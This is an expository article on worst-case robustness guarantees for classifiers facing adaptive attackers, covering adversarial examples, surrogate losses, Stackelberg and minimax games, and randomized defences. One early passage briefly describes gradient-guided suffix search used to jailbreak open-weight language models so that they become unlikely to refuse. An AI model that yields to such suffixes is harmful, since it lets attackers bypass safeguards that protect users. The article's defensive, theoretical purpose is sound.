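# Worst-Case Guarantees for Fixed Classifiers and Language Models Facing Adaptive Attackers

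## Fixed models, attackers who respond to them, and the losses that score them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. The good ones come close to human accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they can mislabel photographs that someone has altered on purpose. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which no viewer can see. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Attackers can also fool spam filters, malware detectors and language models, for example with reworded emails or doctored prompts.

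A worst-case guarantee is a bound on how badly a particular model can perform when an attacker chooses the input. Test accuracy cannot provide this bound because it is an average over inputs chosen without regard to the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of distinguishing them, but an attacker can search for the failure directly instead of sampling at random.

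### The model and the attacker's choices

A fixed model has parameters, the numbers it learned in training, that are set before the attacker acts. Some models also randomise, for instance by adding noise to each picture before labelling it. The rule for randomising is fixed too, so the attacker knows the probabilities but not the random values drawn. Carlini and colleagues allow these values to be secret because the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot extract them. A single random vector, drawn once and added to every output, would not qualify because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

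For each input, the model computes one number per class, called the class score (or "logit" in the neural-network literature). It outputs the class with the highest score.

The attack set of an input is everything the attacker may put in its place. Pixel intensities usually run from 0 to 255, and in a common attack set for colour photographs, the attacker can change each one by at most 8, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. This limits the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. Other attack sets limit the L2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance, which stays small when many pixels change slightly) or the L0 distance (the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes). For text, the attacker might replace some tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, with others of similar meaning, or keep the request as it is and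 add a suffix. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes attacks that use the model's internals to search for a suffix that makes a refusal unlikely, and the suffixes they find work even though they don't resemble anything a user would type.

Choosing the boundary requires a judgement about the world, and the usual choices are more convenient than realistic. A malware author does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues call distance limits on pixels a highly limited picture of real threats, but defend them because the limits are precise enough to test and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones.

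The attack set covers what the attacker can do. A full threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows, and the 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work on spam filters had unrealistically given the attacker perfect knowledge of the classifier, and they studied how an attacker could learn enough about it to evade it. Later practice returned to assuming a fully informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole defence, following the cryptographic principle, stated by Kerckhoffs in 1883, that nobody should count on keeping a method secret. This assumption is cautious because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one, while the reverse does not follow.

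An attack that uses such knowledge is called adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the working definition of an adaptive attack as one that is built after the defence has been completely specified and is restricted only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker can start again.

The best response is the member of the attack set that maximises the attacker's payoff against this fixed model. Adaptive attackers try to find it, but finding it exactly is usually infeasible. An 8/255 attack set around even a small photograph contains far more pictures than any computer could try, so in practice attackers search for a good member and may miss the best one.

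### Errors, and the losses that stand in for them

Write $z_1, \dots, z_m$ for the class scores, $y$ for the right class and $A(x)$ for the attack set of input $x$. The model's error is the share of inputs it misclassifies. Its adversarial error is the share of inputs for which at least one member of the attack set fools it:

$$\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \in A(x) \text{ gets a label other than } y\big]$$

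Adversarial accuracy is one minus adversarial error. Because the attacker may leave the input unchanged, adversarial error is never below ordinary error. A classifier that is right 80% of the time therefore has an adversarial error of at least 20%.

Error is what people care about, and it is awkward to work with. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the moment the top score changes hands and is flat everywhere else. The standard way to train or attack a network is to compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most, and a flat function has none to offer. So both sides usually work with a surrogate loss, a continuous quantity that they optimise in place of the error count. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, list three common ones, the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, the cross-entropy and the squared error:

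$$L_{\text{cw}} = \max_{l \neq y} z_l - z_y$$

$$L_{\text{ce}} = \ln\Big(\sum_{i} e^{z_i}\Big) - z_y$$

$$L_{\text{mse}} = (z_y - 1)^2 + \sum_{l \neq y} z_l^2$$

The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. It is negative when the model is right and positive when it is wrong. At zero, two classes tie, and authors differ on whether to count that as an error. Carlini and Wagner wrote their version for an attacker who wants one particular wrong label, so it uses that label in place of the right one, and the attacker minimizes it. The form with the right label, which the attacker maximizes, is now the usual one. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the right class's probability. Squared error measures how far the scores are from the ideal values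 of 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest.

Suppose a model gives a picture the scores cat 2, dog 1 and fox −1, so it answers "cat". If the picture shows a cat, the three losses are −1, about 0.35 and 3. If it shows a dog, they are 1, about 1.35 and 5. All three are higher when the answer is wrong, but only the first changes sign. A reader cannot tell from a squared error of 3 alone whether the model answered correctly.

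### Two things called "margin loss"

In the theory of two-class problems the labels are −1 and +1, the model produces a single score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the answer. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, use the word "margin" for the product $y f(x)$, which is positive when the model is right. A margin-based loss is any loss that depends on this product and nothing else. The family is large:

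- the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-yf})$
- the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - yf)$, from support vector machines
- the exponential loss, $e^{-yf}$, from the boosting algorithm AdaBoost

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, call the family "margin losses" for short, while Gao and colleagues use "margin loss" for the Carlini-Wagner difference of scores. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, use the ρ-margin loss, a member of the two-class family. It equals 1 for every wrong answer and falls linearly to 0 as the margin grows to ρ.

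When a model has exactly two classes, with scores $z_+$ and $z_-$, the losses from both vocabularies can be written in terms of $f = z_+ - z_-$. The Carlini-Wagner loss becomes $-yf$, the margin with its sign flipped, which is why Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use the term "negative margin" in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-yf})$. So with two classes cross-entropy is a margin-based loss, but it is a different function from the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. The two-class theory, as set up by Bartlett and colleagues and by Frank and Niles-Weed, doesn't cover the Carlini-Wagner loss, because both versions require nonnegative losses and $-yf$ is negative whenever the model is right.

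Much confusion about which guarantees hold comes from mixing up these two meanings of "margin loss". Someone who learned the term from Bartlett and colleagues may wrongly assume that a theorem about "the margin loss" in Gao and colleagues covers logistic loss. Similarly, a theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed about non-negative functions of $yf$ does not cover the Carlini-Wagner loss. The longer names, Carlini-Wagner margin loss and margin-based loss, distinguish the two.

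### A game in which the defender moves first

The defender deploys a model, and the attacker studies it before choosing inputs. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and plays a best response. Heinrich von Stackelberg used such games in 1934 to analyse competition between firms. *Learning in Structured Stackelberg Games* (2025) mentions security agencies that commit to patrols before attackers pick a target, and AI companies that deploy a model before users find ways to misuse it.

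The game is zero-sum if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This requires that both players score the outcome with the same loss, and that the attacker faces no penalties for its actions and has no other goals. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) treats a game that is not zero-sum, in which a learner commits to its weights and a data generator then sees them and pushes the predictions towards its own targets, incurring a penalty for each change. Robey and colleagues point out that the game is also not zero-sum when the attacker maximises a difference of scores while the defender minimises cross-entropy, even if both ultimately care about errors.

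The distinction matters when the attacker has several best responses. In a zero-sum game, they all give the defender the same loss. In other games, the defender's loss can depend on which one the attacker picks, so an analyst has to specify whether the attacker breaks ties for or against the defender. *Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) calls the first assumption optimistic and the second pessimistic.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), the first systematic treatment of classification as a game, studied spam filters in a game that was not zero-sum. The spammer earned 20 points for each spam email that got through. In one version the spammer could add harmless words to an email, losing 1 point for each, and in another could swap words for dictionary synonyms. The filter lost 1 point for missing a spam email but 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. On a collection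 with 481 spam emails, and with the penalty for blocking legitimate mail at 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam emails before the spammer responded and all 481 after the spammer's best response by adding words. A second filter, which Dalvi and colleagues designed to expect those changes, missed 93.

The spammer in that experiment responded to the first filter, and the second filter then responded to the spammer. Because the defender moved last, the 93 is not a worst-case guarantee and doesn't limit what a spammer could do after studying the second filter. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the added-words game for more rounds, the two sides never settled, and the filter's results swung back and forth between two levels.

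The version that became standard for neural networks puts the defender first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from the harm that a best-responding attacker does to a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$:

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem. It is taken separately for each input, because changing one picture does not restrict how the attacker may change the next. The expectation averages the resulting losses over inputs. Training is the outer problem of finding the $\theta$ that minimizes $\rho(\theta)$. Gao and colleagues prove that such a $\theta$ exists if the parameters are bounded and the loss is continuous. Mądry and colleagues trace this min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald.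 Their training method, adversarial training, runs an attack on each training picture and trains the network on the result.

Once the model is fixed, only the inner maximum is left, and $\rho(\theta)$ is a ceiling on the average loss. The ceiling also holds for attackers with other motives, because they must still choose from the attack set, and no attack in the set causes a loss above the maximum. Mądry and colleagues conclude that a small adversarial loss guarantees that no allowed attack will fool the network. How small it has to be depends on the loss function and on the averaging, because a low average can include a few inputs on which the attacker always wins. Computing $\rho(\theta)$ is also difficult. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack, and a better attack could only lower that figure.

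### A guarantee names a model, an attack set and a loss

Every worst-case guarantee involves a fixed model, an attacker who responds to it, and a loss, and changing any of the three changes the claim. For example, suppose a model labels a single grey square "light" or "dark" based on its brightness $p$, which ranges from 0 to 255. The score for "light" is $(p - 128)/8$, and the score for "dark" is always 0. One square has brightness 140, and its correct label is "light".

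Suppose the attacker can shift the brightness by up to 8. The Carlini-Wagner loss is highest when they darken the square to 132, where the scores are 0.5 and 0 and the loss is −0.5. Because this maximum is negative, no allowed shift causes an error on this square.

If we widen the attack set to shifts of up to 16, the attacker reaches 124, the loss rises to 0.5, and the model answers "dark". This does not break the first guarantee, which covered only shifts of up to 8. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to published defences. In their example, a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to an L2 distance of 1.5. An attack that needs a larger distance may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute that claim.

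With shifts of 8 again, an update could change the model by moving its threshold, so that the score for "light" becomes $(p - 136)/8$. The new model would still label the untouched square correctly, and an ordinary test on that square would show no difference. But if an attacker darkens the square to 132, its score for "light" is −0.5, and the model labels it incorrectly.

Finally, we can keep the original model and attack set and score the outcome by squared error. Over the allowed range, the score for "light" rises from 0.5 at brightness 132 to 2.5 at brightness 148. Squared error compares this score with 1, so the loss is 0.25 at the dark end and 2.25 at the bright end. An attacker who maximises squared error therefore brightens the square to 148, where the model is most clearly right. "Squared error at most 2.25" is a true worst-case bound for this model and attack set, but it does not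 rule out errors, because a light square at brightness 127 would be labelled "dark" with a squared error of only about 1.27. A cross-entropy bound does rule out errors in this example, because the worst loss, about 0.47 at brightness 132, is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the minimum loss for a wrong answer.

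## What a defender who commits first can guarantee

The ceiling $\rho(\theta)$ on a fixed model's average loss follows from one inequality. Suppose an attacker follows some rule $a$, which replaces each input $x$ with a member $a(x)$ of its attack set. For every input and its right label $y$,

$$L\big(f_\theta(a(x)), y\big) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in A(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)$$

because $a(x)$ is one of the candidates on the right. Averaging both sides over inputs shows that the attacker's expected damage is at most $\rho(\theta)$. The argument uses nothing about what the attacker wants or knows. No smaller number would cover every attacker, because an attacker who plays the best response on every input causes a loss of exactly $\rho(\theta)$.

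Choosing at random does not help the attacker when the defender commits first, since an average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares four kinds of attacker: one who picks the worst point for each input, one who follows a fixed rule, one who follows a random rule, and one who reshapes the whole distribution of each class without moving anything too far. All four produce the same worst-case loss if the loss is upper semi-continuous, meaning it may jump up at a single point but not down. An error count that treats ties as errors usually meets this condition.

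The average assumes that the attacker does not choose the inputs. If a model has an adversarial error of 2% and the attacker can choose which picture to start from, they will pick one of the vulnerable 2% and succeed every time. Against that attacker, only the separate maximum for each input is informative.

### When a best model exists

There may be no model with the lowest worst-case loss, because models can keep improving without ever reaching a best one. For the grey square of brightness 140, with shifts of up to 8, multiplying the score for "light" by a positive constant $k$ makes the worst cross-entropy $\ln(1 + e^{-0.5k})$. This is 0.47 at $k = 1$ and 0.007 at $k = 10$, and it keeps falling towards 0 without reaching it as $k$ grows. The model's answers stay the same throughout, because the threshold stays at 128.

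Limiting the parameters removes this problem. Gao and colleagues fix the architecture and keep every parameter between $-E$ and $E$. They show that if two parameter settings are a distance $d$ apart, the scores of the two networks differ by at most $\Delta d$ on every input, for some constant $\Delta$. The three standard losses change by at most a constant $\Psi$ times the change in the scores. So for any input and any attack on it, the losses of two models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by at most $c = \Psi\Delta\,\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert$.

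Now let $x_1$ be the attacker's best response to $\theta_1$ on some input. Then

$$\max_{x'} L(f_{\theta_1}(x'), y) = L(f_{\theta_1}(x_1), y) \le L(f_{\theta_2}(x_1), y) + c \le \max_{x'} L(f_{\theta_2}(x'), y) + c$$

The same holds with the two models swapped. Averaging over inputs gives $|\rho(\theta_1) - \rho(\theta_2)| \le c$, so the worst-case loss is continuous in the parameters. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set attains its minimum, so a best model exists. Gao and colleagues state the continuity result only for models with a single best response, but the inequality above holds without that assumption. For their main theorem, they take a sequence of ever better models and show that its limit is optimal. The proof above also works for any other continuous loss, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set is uniformly continuous.

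Adversarial training looks for a Stackelberg equilibrium, which is the best model together with an attacker's best response to it. The theorem doesn't show how to find this equilibrium or how low its loss is. Even finding the attacker's best response is usually NP-hard, as Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. The minimum loss also depends on the architecture and the attack set. It cannot increase when the network is made wider or deeper, or decrease when the attack set is enlarged.

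### Counting errors instead

The proof fails when the payoff is the error count, because that count is discontinuous. Suppose half the squares are dark, with brightness exactly 100, and the other half are light, with brightness spread evenly between 116 and 216. The attacker can shift brightness by up to 8, and a tie counts as an error, as in the error-counting game of Gao and colleagues.

No threshold is best in this example. The attacker can raise a dark square to 108. With a threshold of 109, the dark squares are safe, but the attacker can cause every light square below 117 to be misclassified. Those are 1% of the light squares, so the adversarial error is 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to 108.5 halves the error, and lowering it to 108.25 halves it again. But at exactly 108, the attacker can bring every dark square to a tie, and the error jumps to 50%.

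A more complex network would not help. To classify the attacked dark squares correctly, it must score "dark" strictly higher than "light" at brightness 108. Because its scores are continuous, "dark" also scores higher slightly above 108, where the attacker can move some light squares. Gao and colleagues claim, in their theorem on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss, that a most accurate model exists for every distribution, but none exists in this example. One would exist if ties counted as correct, but the model would then get credit for squares where it scores both labels equally.

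On a finite sample, the adversarial error has a minimum under either convention, because with $N$ inputs it can take only the finitely many values $0, 1/N, 2/N, \ldots, 1$. For example, if the darkest light square in the sample has brightness 116.1, every threshold strictly between 108 and 108.1 makes no errors on the sample.

The optimal thresholds then form an interval. Gao and colleagues show a similar result for networks. Under a mild assumption, small changes to an optimal network's parameters leave its adversarial accuracy on the sample unchanged. They used this freedom to improve ordinary accuracy by retraining a small network on 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, letting its parameters change by at most 3%. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, and its measured accuracy under attack stayed at 40.1%.

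### Three orders of play

The defender who publishes a model gives something away, and Gao and colleagues measure how much by changing who moves first. Write $\varphi(\theta, a)$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on a finite sample that the attacker has altered according to $a$. If the defender moves first, the outcome is

$$V_{\text{defender first}} = \min_\theta \max_a \varphi(\theta, a)$$

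If the attacker has to commit to the altered inputs and the defender then picks a model for them, it is

$$V_{\text{attacker first}} = \max_a \min_\theta \varphi(\theta, a)$$

The players can also choose simultaneously and at random, each knowing the payoffs but not the other's choice. With bounded parameters and a continuous loss, this game has a mixed Nash equilibrium, a pair of probability distributions such that neither player gains by changing their own. Call the expected loss there $V_{\text{simultaneous}}$. Then

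$$V_{\text{defender first}} \ge V_{\text{simultaneous}} \ge V_{\text{attacker first}}$$

The left inequality holds because the defender in the simultaneous game can play the model that is optimal for moving first. No attack on this model, or random choice among attacks, causes more than $V_{\text{defender first}}$. The defender's equilibrium strategy does at least as well as this model against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so $V_{\text{simultaneous}}$ is no higher than $V_{\text{defender first}}$. The right inequality holds because the attacker can play the attack that is optimal for moving first. This attack causes at least $V_{\text{attacker first}}$ against every model, and therefore against every mixture of models, so $V_{\text{simultaneous}}$ is no lower than $V_{\text{attacker first}}$.

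Gao and colleagues give a game with two models and two attacks in which both inequalities are strict. It contains a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and with $a = 0.5$ the defender's losses are:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Model 2 | −1 | 0 |

If the defender moves first, the attacker answers model 1 with attack 1 and model 2 with attack 2, and the loss is 0 either way. If the attacker moves first, the defender answers attack 1 with model 2, for a loss of −1, and attack 2 with model 1, for a loss of −0.5, so the attacker chooses attack 2.

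In the simultaneous game, suppose the defender plays model 1 with probability $q$. Its average payoff is $-(1 - q)$ against attack 1 and $-0.5q$ against attack 2. Both equal −1/3 at $q = 2/3$. If the attacker plays attack 1 with probability 1/3, both models also have an average payoff of −1/3, so neither player can gain by deviating. The value of the game is therefore −1/3, compared with 0 when the defender picks a model after seeing the attack and −1/2 when it must first commit to a single model.

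Only the first of these is a guarantee for a single published model. The attacker-first value describes an attack built to work on models the attacker has not seen, which researchers call a transferable or universal attack. A defender who tunes a model to known attacks and then reports its loss on them is also reporting the result of moving second, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their second spam filter.

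### When the order stops mattering

The gap between the first and last values can close if the defender has more models to choose from. Pydi and Jog study two-class problems where the defender can label any measurable set of inputs "light" and the rest "dark". (Measurability excludes only sets too irregular to have a well-defined probability.) They prove that the defender-first and attacker-first values are then equal for the error count. In ordinary space, with distance given by a norm, an optimal decision region and an optimal attack both exist. Their result covers the squares above, where the region "dark up to and including 108" makes no errors, although no network with continuous scores can match it under the strict rule for ties.

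They also give a formula for the common value. When the two classes are equally frequent and the attacker can move inputs by up to $\epsilon$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - D_\epsilon\big)$$

where $D_\epsilon$ is the share of each class left over after pairing off as many inputs as possible with inputs of the other class at most $2\epsilon$ away. The attacker can move both members of such a pair to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives one answer there, so it gets one of them wrong.

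Pairing shows that the attacker can force this much error without seeing the model. The harder half of the theorem is that a single classifier can limit every attacker to this much error. On a finite sample, this follows from König's theorem in graph theory. Suppose we draw a line between two inputs of different classes whenever they are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. A classifier can protect a group of inputs against all attacks exactly when no line joins two of them, so every line must touch at least one input that the classifier gives up. By König's theorem, when all lines run between two groups, the smallest set of inputs that touches every line has as many inputs as the largest pairing has pairs. By giving up that set, the defender suffers no more error than the attacker can force. For general distributions, Pydi and Jog use a counterpart from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient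 ways to move one distribution onto another.

Frank and Niles-Weed extended the result to surrogate losses in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022). *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) presents both theorems together. The surrogate version covers margin-based losses that are continuous, never increase with the margin and fall to 0 as the margin grows, such as the logistic and hinge losses. The defender may choose any measurable score function, including one that takes infinite values.

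These theorems don't cover a network with a fixed architecture, because the defender in the proofs can draw the region wherever the attacker's best strategy requires. Meunier and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. Half of all inputs are at 0 on a line and belong to class −1. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between the points −1 and +1. The attacker can move each input by up to 1.

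Suppose the defender has only two classifiers. The left one answers "+1" below −½, the right one answers "+1" above ½, and both answer "−1" elsewhere. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the inputs at 0 to −1 and the inputs at ±1 to 0, so the classifier gets every input wrong. The right classifier fails in the same way, so the defender-first value is 1. If the attacker has to move first and send all inputs at 0 to a single place, the defender can pick a classifier that labels them correctly there, and the error falls to ½.

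The gap arose because the defender had only a short list of classifiers to choose from. With all classifiers available, the value is ½ whichever side moves first. Every class −1 input is within reach of a class +1 input, so the attacker can pair off all the inputs, and a classifier that always answers "−1" is wrong exactly half the time.

Meunier and colleagues mention one other case in which the gap closes for single models, which is when the parameter set and the loss are both convex, as in a linear model with logistic loss. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, but the value from the minimax theorems still gives a useful lower bound, since no architecture can have a lower adversarial error than the best measurable classifier.

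### Committing to a random choice

The defender can also commit to a probability distribution over models and draw a new one for every query. Against an attacker who knows the distribution $\mu$ but not the draw, the worst-case loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \mu}\, L\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker now needs one altered input that does well against the models on average. In the example on the line, suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between the left and right classifiers. The attacker can still fool both with every class +1 input by moving it to 0. But moving an input that starts at 0 left or right fools only one of them. The error is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, compared with 1 for either classifier alone.

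Meunier and colleagues prove that this kind of commitment makes the order of play irrelevant again, even for a fixed architecture. For any given set of models, both orders give the same value if the defender can mix over the models, the attacker can also randomise, and the loss is bounded and upper semi-continuous in the input. In the two-by-two game, a defender who announces "model 1 with probability 2/3" keeps the loss at −1/3 even when the attacker hears this. A best mixture exists if the parameter set is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary parameters) and the loss never jumps up at a single parameter setting. An error count that treats ties as errors can violate the last condition, and then the defender can get as close to the value as desired but may not reach it.

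Researchers disagreed for some years about whether mixtures beat every deterministic classifier. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that they do when the attacker is penalized for each input moved or for the distance moved. Such an attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it, which leaves a strip on each side of the boundary with no inputs from the class originally there. The defender can then improve by switching the answer in that strip, so the old attack is no longer the best response. No deterministic classifier and attack are therefore ever best responses to each other, and mixing the switched classifier with the original lowers the defender's loss.

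The penalty is essential to the result of Pinot and colleagues. Pydi and Jog prove that without it, a classifier and an attack that are best responses to each other do exist for two classes in Euclidean space. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) describes Pinot and colleagues' result as one about attackers who use deterministic strategies. That restriction matters less than the penalty, because the attacker always has a deterministic best response to a fixed mixture of classifiers.

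With two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty for changing inputs, some deterministic classifier does at least as well as any given random one. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the random classifier answers "+1" on input $x$. Each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "+1" when $h(x) > t$. If an attacker can push $h$ as low as 0.3 on a class +1 input, they fool the random classifier with probability 0.7. They also fool every deterministic classifier with $t$ of 0.3 or more, which is 70% of them. The two rates also match for class −1, so the random classifier's adversarial error is the average over all these deterministic classifiers, and at least one of them is no worse than the average.

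In the example on the line, levels below ½ give a classifier with error 1, and levels from ½ up give the constant answer "−1", with error ½. These errors average to ¾, the error of the mixture. The constant classifier does better than the mixture but was not one of the defender's two options, and this reconciles most of the findings. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which a mixture beats every classifier in the set it draws from. For common kinds of randomisation, it also describes a larger set of deterministic classifiers that contains a better one. A defender who can only train networks of one architecture may have no practical way to reach that larger set, in which case the mixture is a real gain.

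With three classes, a randomized classifier can do better than any deterministic one. For example, a cat, a dog and a fox could sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose sides are 1.9 times the attacker's radius. The attacker can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier gives only one answer at that point, so it can be made to misclassify at least one animal in each pair. At most one animal is then safe, and the adversarial error is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a fair coin between the two possible answers wherever two animals' ranges overlap has an adversarial error of ½. König's theorem does not apply here because the lines joining confusable animals form a triangle instead of running between two groups.

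Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, observe that most of the theory had covered only two classes, and use graph theory to study more. The minimax theorems extend to many classes and general losses, but in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) the classifier outputs a probability for each class, so it may randomise. An optimal classifier can also be hard to identify. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2022) constructs a candidate but does not claim that it is measurable except in special cases, such as a finite sample.

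### How much a mixture of two networks can gain

For two given classifiers, the gain follows from four shares of the inputs. Let $p_1$ be the share on which the attacker can fool only the first classifier and $p_2$ the share on which only the second is vulnerable. Let $p_{12}$ be the share on which a single altered input fools both, and $s$ the share on which the attacker can fool either one but needs different altered inputs to do so. If the defender uses the first classifier with probability $\alpha$, the adversarial error is

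$$\alpha p_1 + (1 - \alpha) p_2 + p_{12} + \max(\alpha, 1 - \alpha)\, s$$

This is a straight line on each side of $\alpha = ½$, so its minimum is at 0, ½ or 1. The defender should therefore either pick between the two classifiers with a fair coin or always use the same one. The coin beats using either classifier alone exactly when $s$ is larger than the difference between their adversarial errors. The defender therefore gains nothing by mixing two networks that fail on the same altered pictures, and adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) derives the condition on $s$ and extends the analysis to more than two classifiers.

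The attacker can also target only the first classifier, and this attack succeeds at least $\alpha$ times as often as it would if the first classifier were used alone. This bound is useful for checking published results. Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples against the first, and used them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. On CIFAR-10 with an attack set of 8/255, they reported 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network.

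If the first member of the mixture is as vulnerable as that single network, an attacker who targets only the first member causes errors on at least 0.8 × 58%, or about 46%, of pictures, so the mixture's accuracy is at most about 54%, even if the second member is never wrong. For attacks limited to an L2 distance of 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but the reported accuracy is 53%, so the attacks in the evaluation probably missed the best response. Pinot and colleagues say that their method has no certified accuracy, and Dbouk and Shanbhag write that later work found existing randomised ensembles more vulnerable than first claimed.

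Meunier and colleagues trained their mixtures against attacks on the whole mixture and reported a smaller gain, just over one percentage point on CIFAR-10. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. They thought the experiments required too much computation to support precise conclusions.

### What happens when the attacker can try again

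All these values assume one draw per attack. Suppose an altered input fools a randomised model 5% of the time and the attacker can submit it repeatedly, with a new independent draw each time. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 40% after 10 tries and 99.4% after 100. To keep the attacker's chance over 100 tries down to 5%, the defender would have to reduce the success rate per draw to about 0.05%.

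How much this matters depends on the setting. A driverless car may pass an altered road sign only once, so the attack has to cause a misreading on that pass. Someone trying to get a file past a malware filter may be able to upload it repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

The calculation also assumes that the 5% is a chance per draw on a single input. A fixed model with an adversarial error of 5% has the same average, but it always fails on 5% of inputs and never on the others, so repeating an attack on one of the others achieves nothing. An average error rate does not distinguish these cases, so a defender who randomises needs to report the attack's success rate on each input and the number of tries allowed.

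One remedy is to draw the randomness in advance and keep it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a procedure that draws $t$ versions of a randomised classifier once and then always answers by majority vote. If each version errs on a given altered input with a probability well below ½, the chance that the majority errs shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. The number of versions needed to cover the whole attack set therefore grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. If an attacker can shift each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by a whole number up to 8 in either direction, there are up to $17^{3072}$ options. The natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700, so the vote might involve thousands of versions, which would take a lot of compute.

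The result is a fixed model, so repeating a query returns the same answer. The vote does not help where the random classifier errs half the time, as with the cat, the dog and the fox. There it only fixes one answer at each point in the overlaps, and the adversarial error returns to at least 2/3.

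## The Carlini-Wagner margin loss: exact for the attacker, not for the defender

An attacker who maximises the Carlini-Wagner margin loss on an input finds an error whenever the attack set contains one, because only the sign of the loss matters for a single input. A defender who minimises the average of the same loss over many inputs can end up with a model that makes far more errors than necessary, because the average also depends on the size of each loss.

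### The largest margin loss and the existence of an error

The loss at a candidate $x'$ is $M(x') = \max_{l \neq y} z_l(x') - z_y(x')$, and $x^*$ denotes a point in the attack set that maximizes $M$. Such a point exists if the scores are continuous and the attack set is closed and bounded.

If a wrong class scores higher than the right one at some $x'$ in the attack set, then $M(x^*) \ge M(x') > 0$, so the model also misclassifies $x^*$. If $M(x^*) < 0$, then $M$ is negative on the whole attack set, and the right class wins everywhere. The attacker therefore only has to check $x^*$. Robey and colleagues state this as a proposition and point out that it holds for any score function, while a similar 2019 theorem by Gowal and colleagues covered only linear ones.

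The remaining case is $M(x^*) = 0$, where the right class ties with a wrong one. According to the proposition, no error exists in this case, but the proof covers only negative values. If ties count as errors, $x^*$ is an error, so an error exists exactly when $M(x^*) \ge 0$.

If the model breaks ties by a fixed rule, a maximum of zero doesn't determine whether the attack set contains an error. Suppose the model picks whichever tied class comes first in the list cat, dog, fox, and the picture shows a dog. The model then gets a tie between cat and dog wrong and a tie between dog and fox right. If the attack set contains one tie of each kind and $M$ is negative elsewhere, the attacker may return the tie between dog and fox and miss the error.

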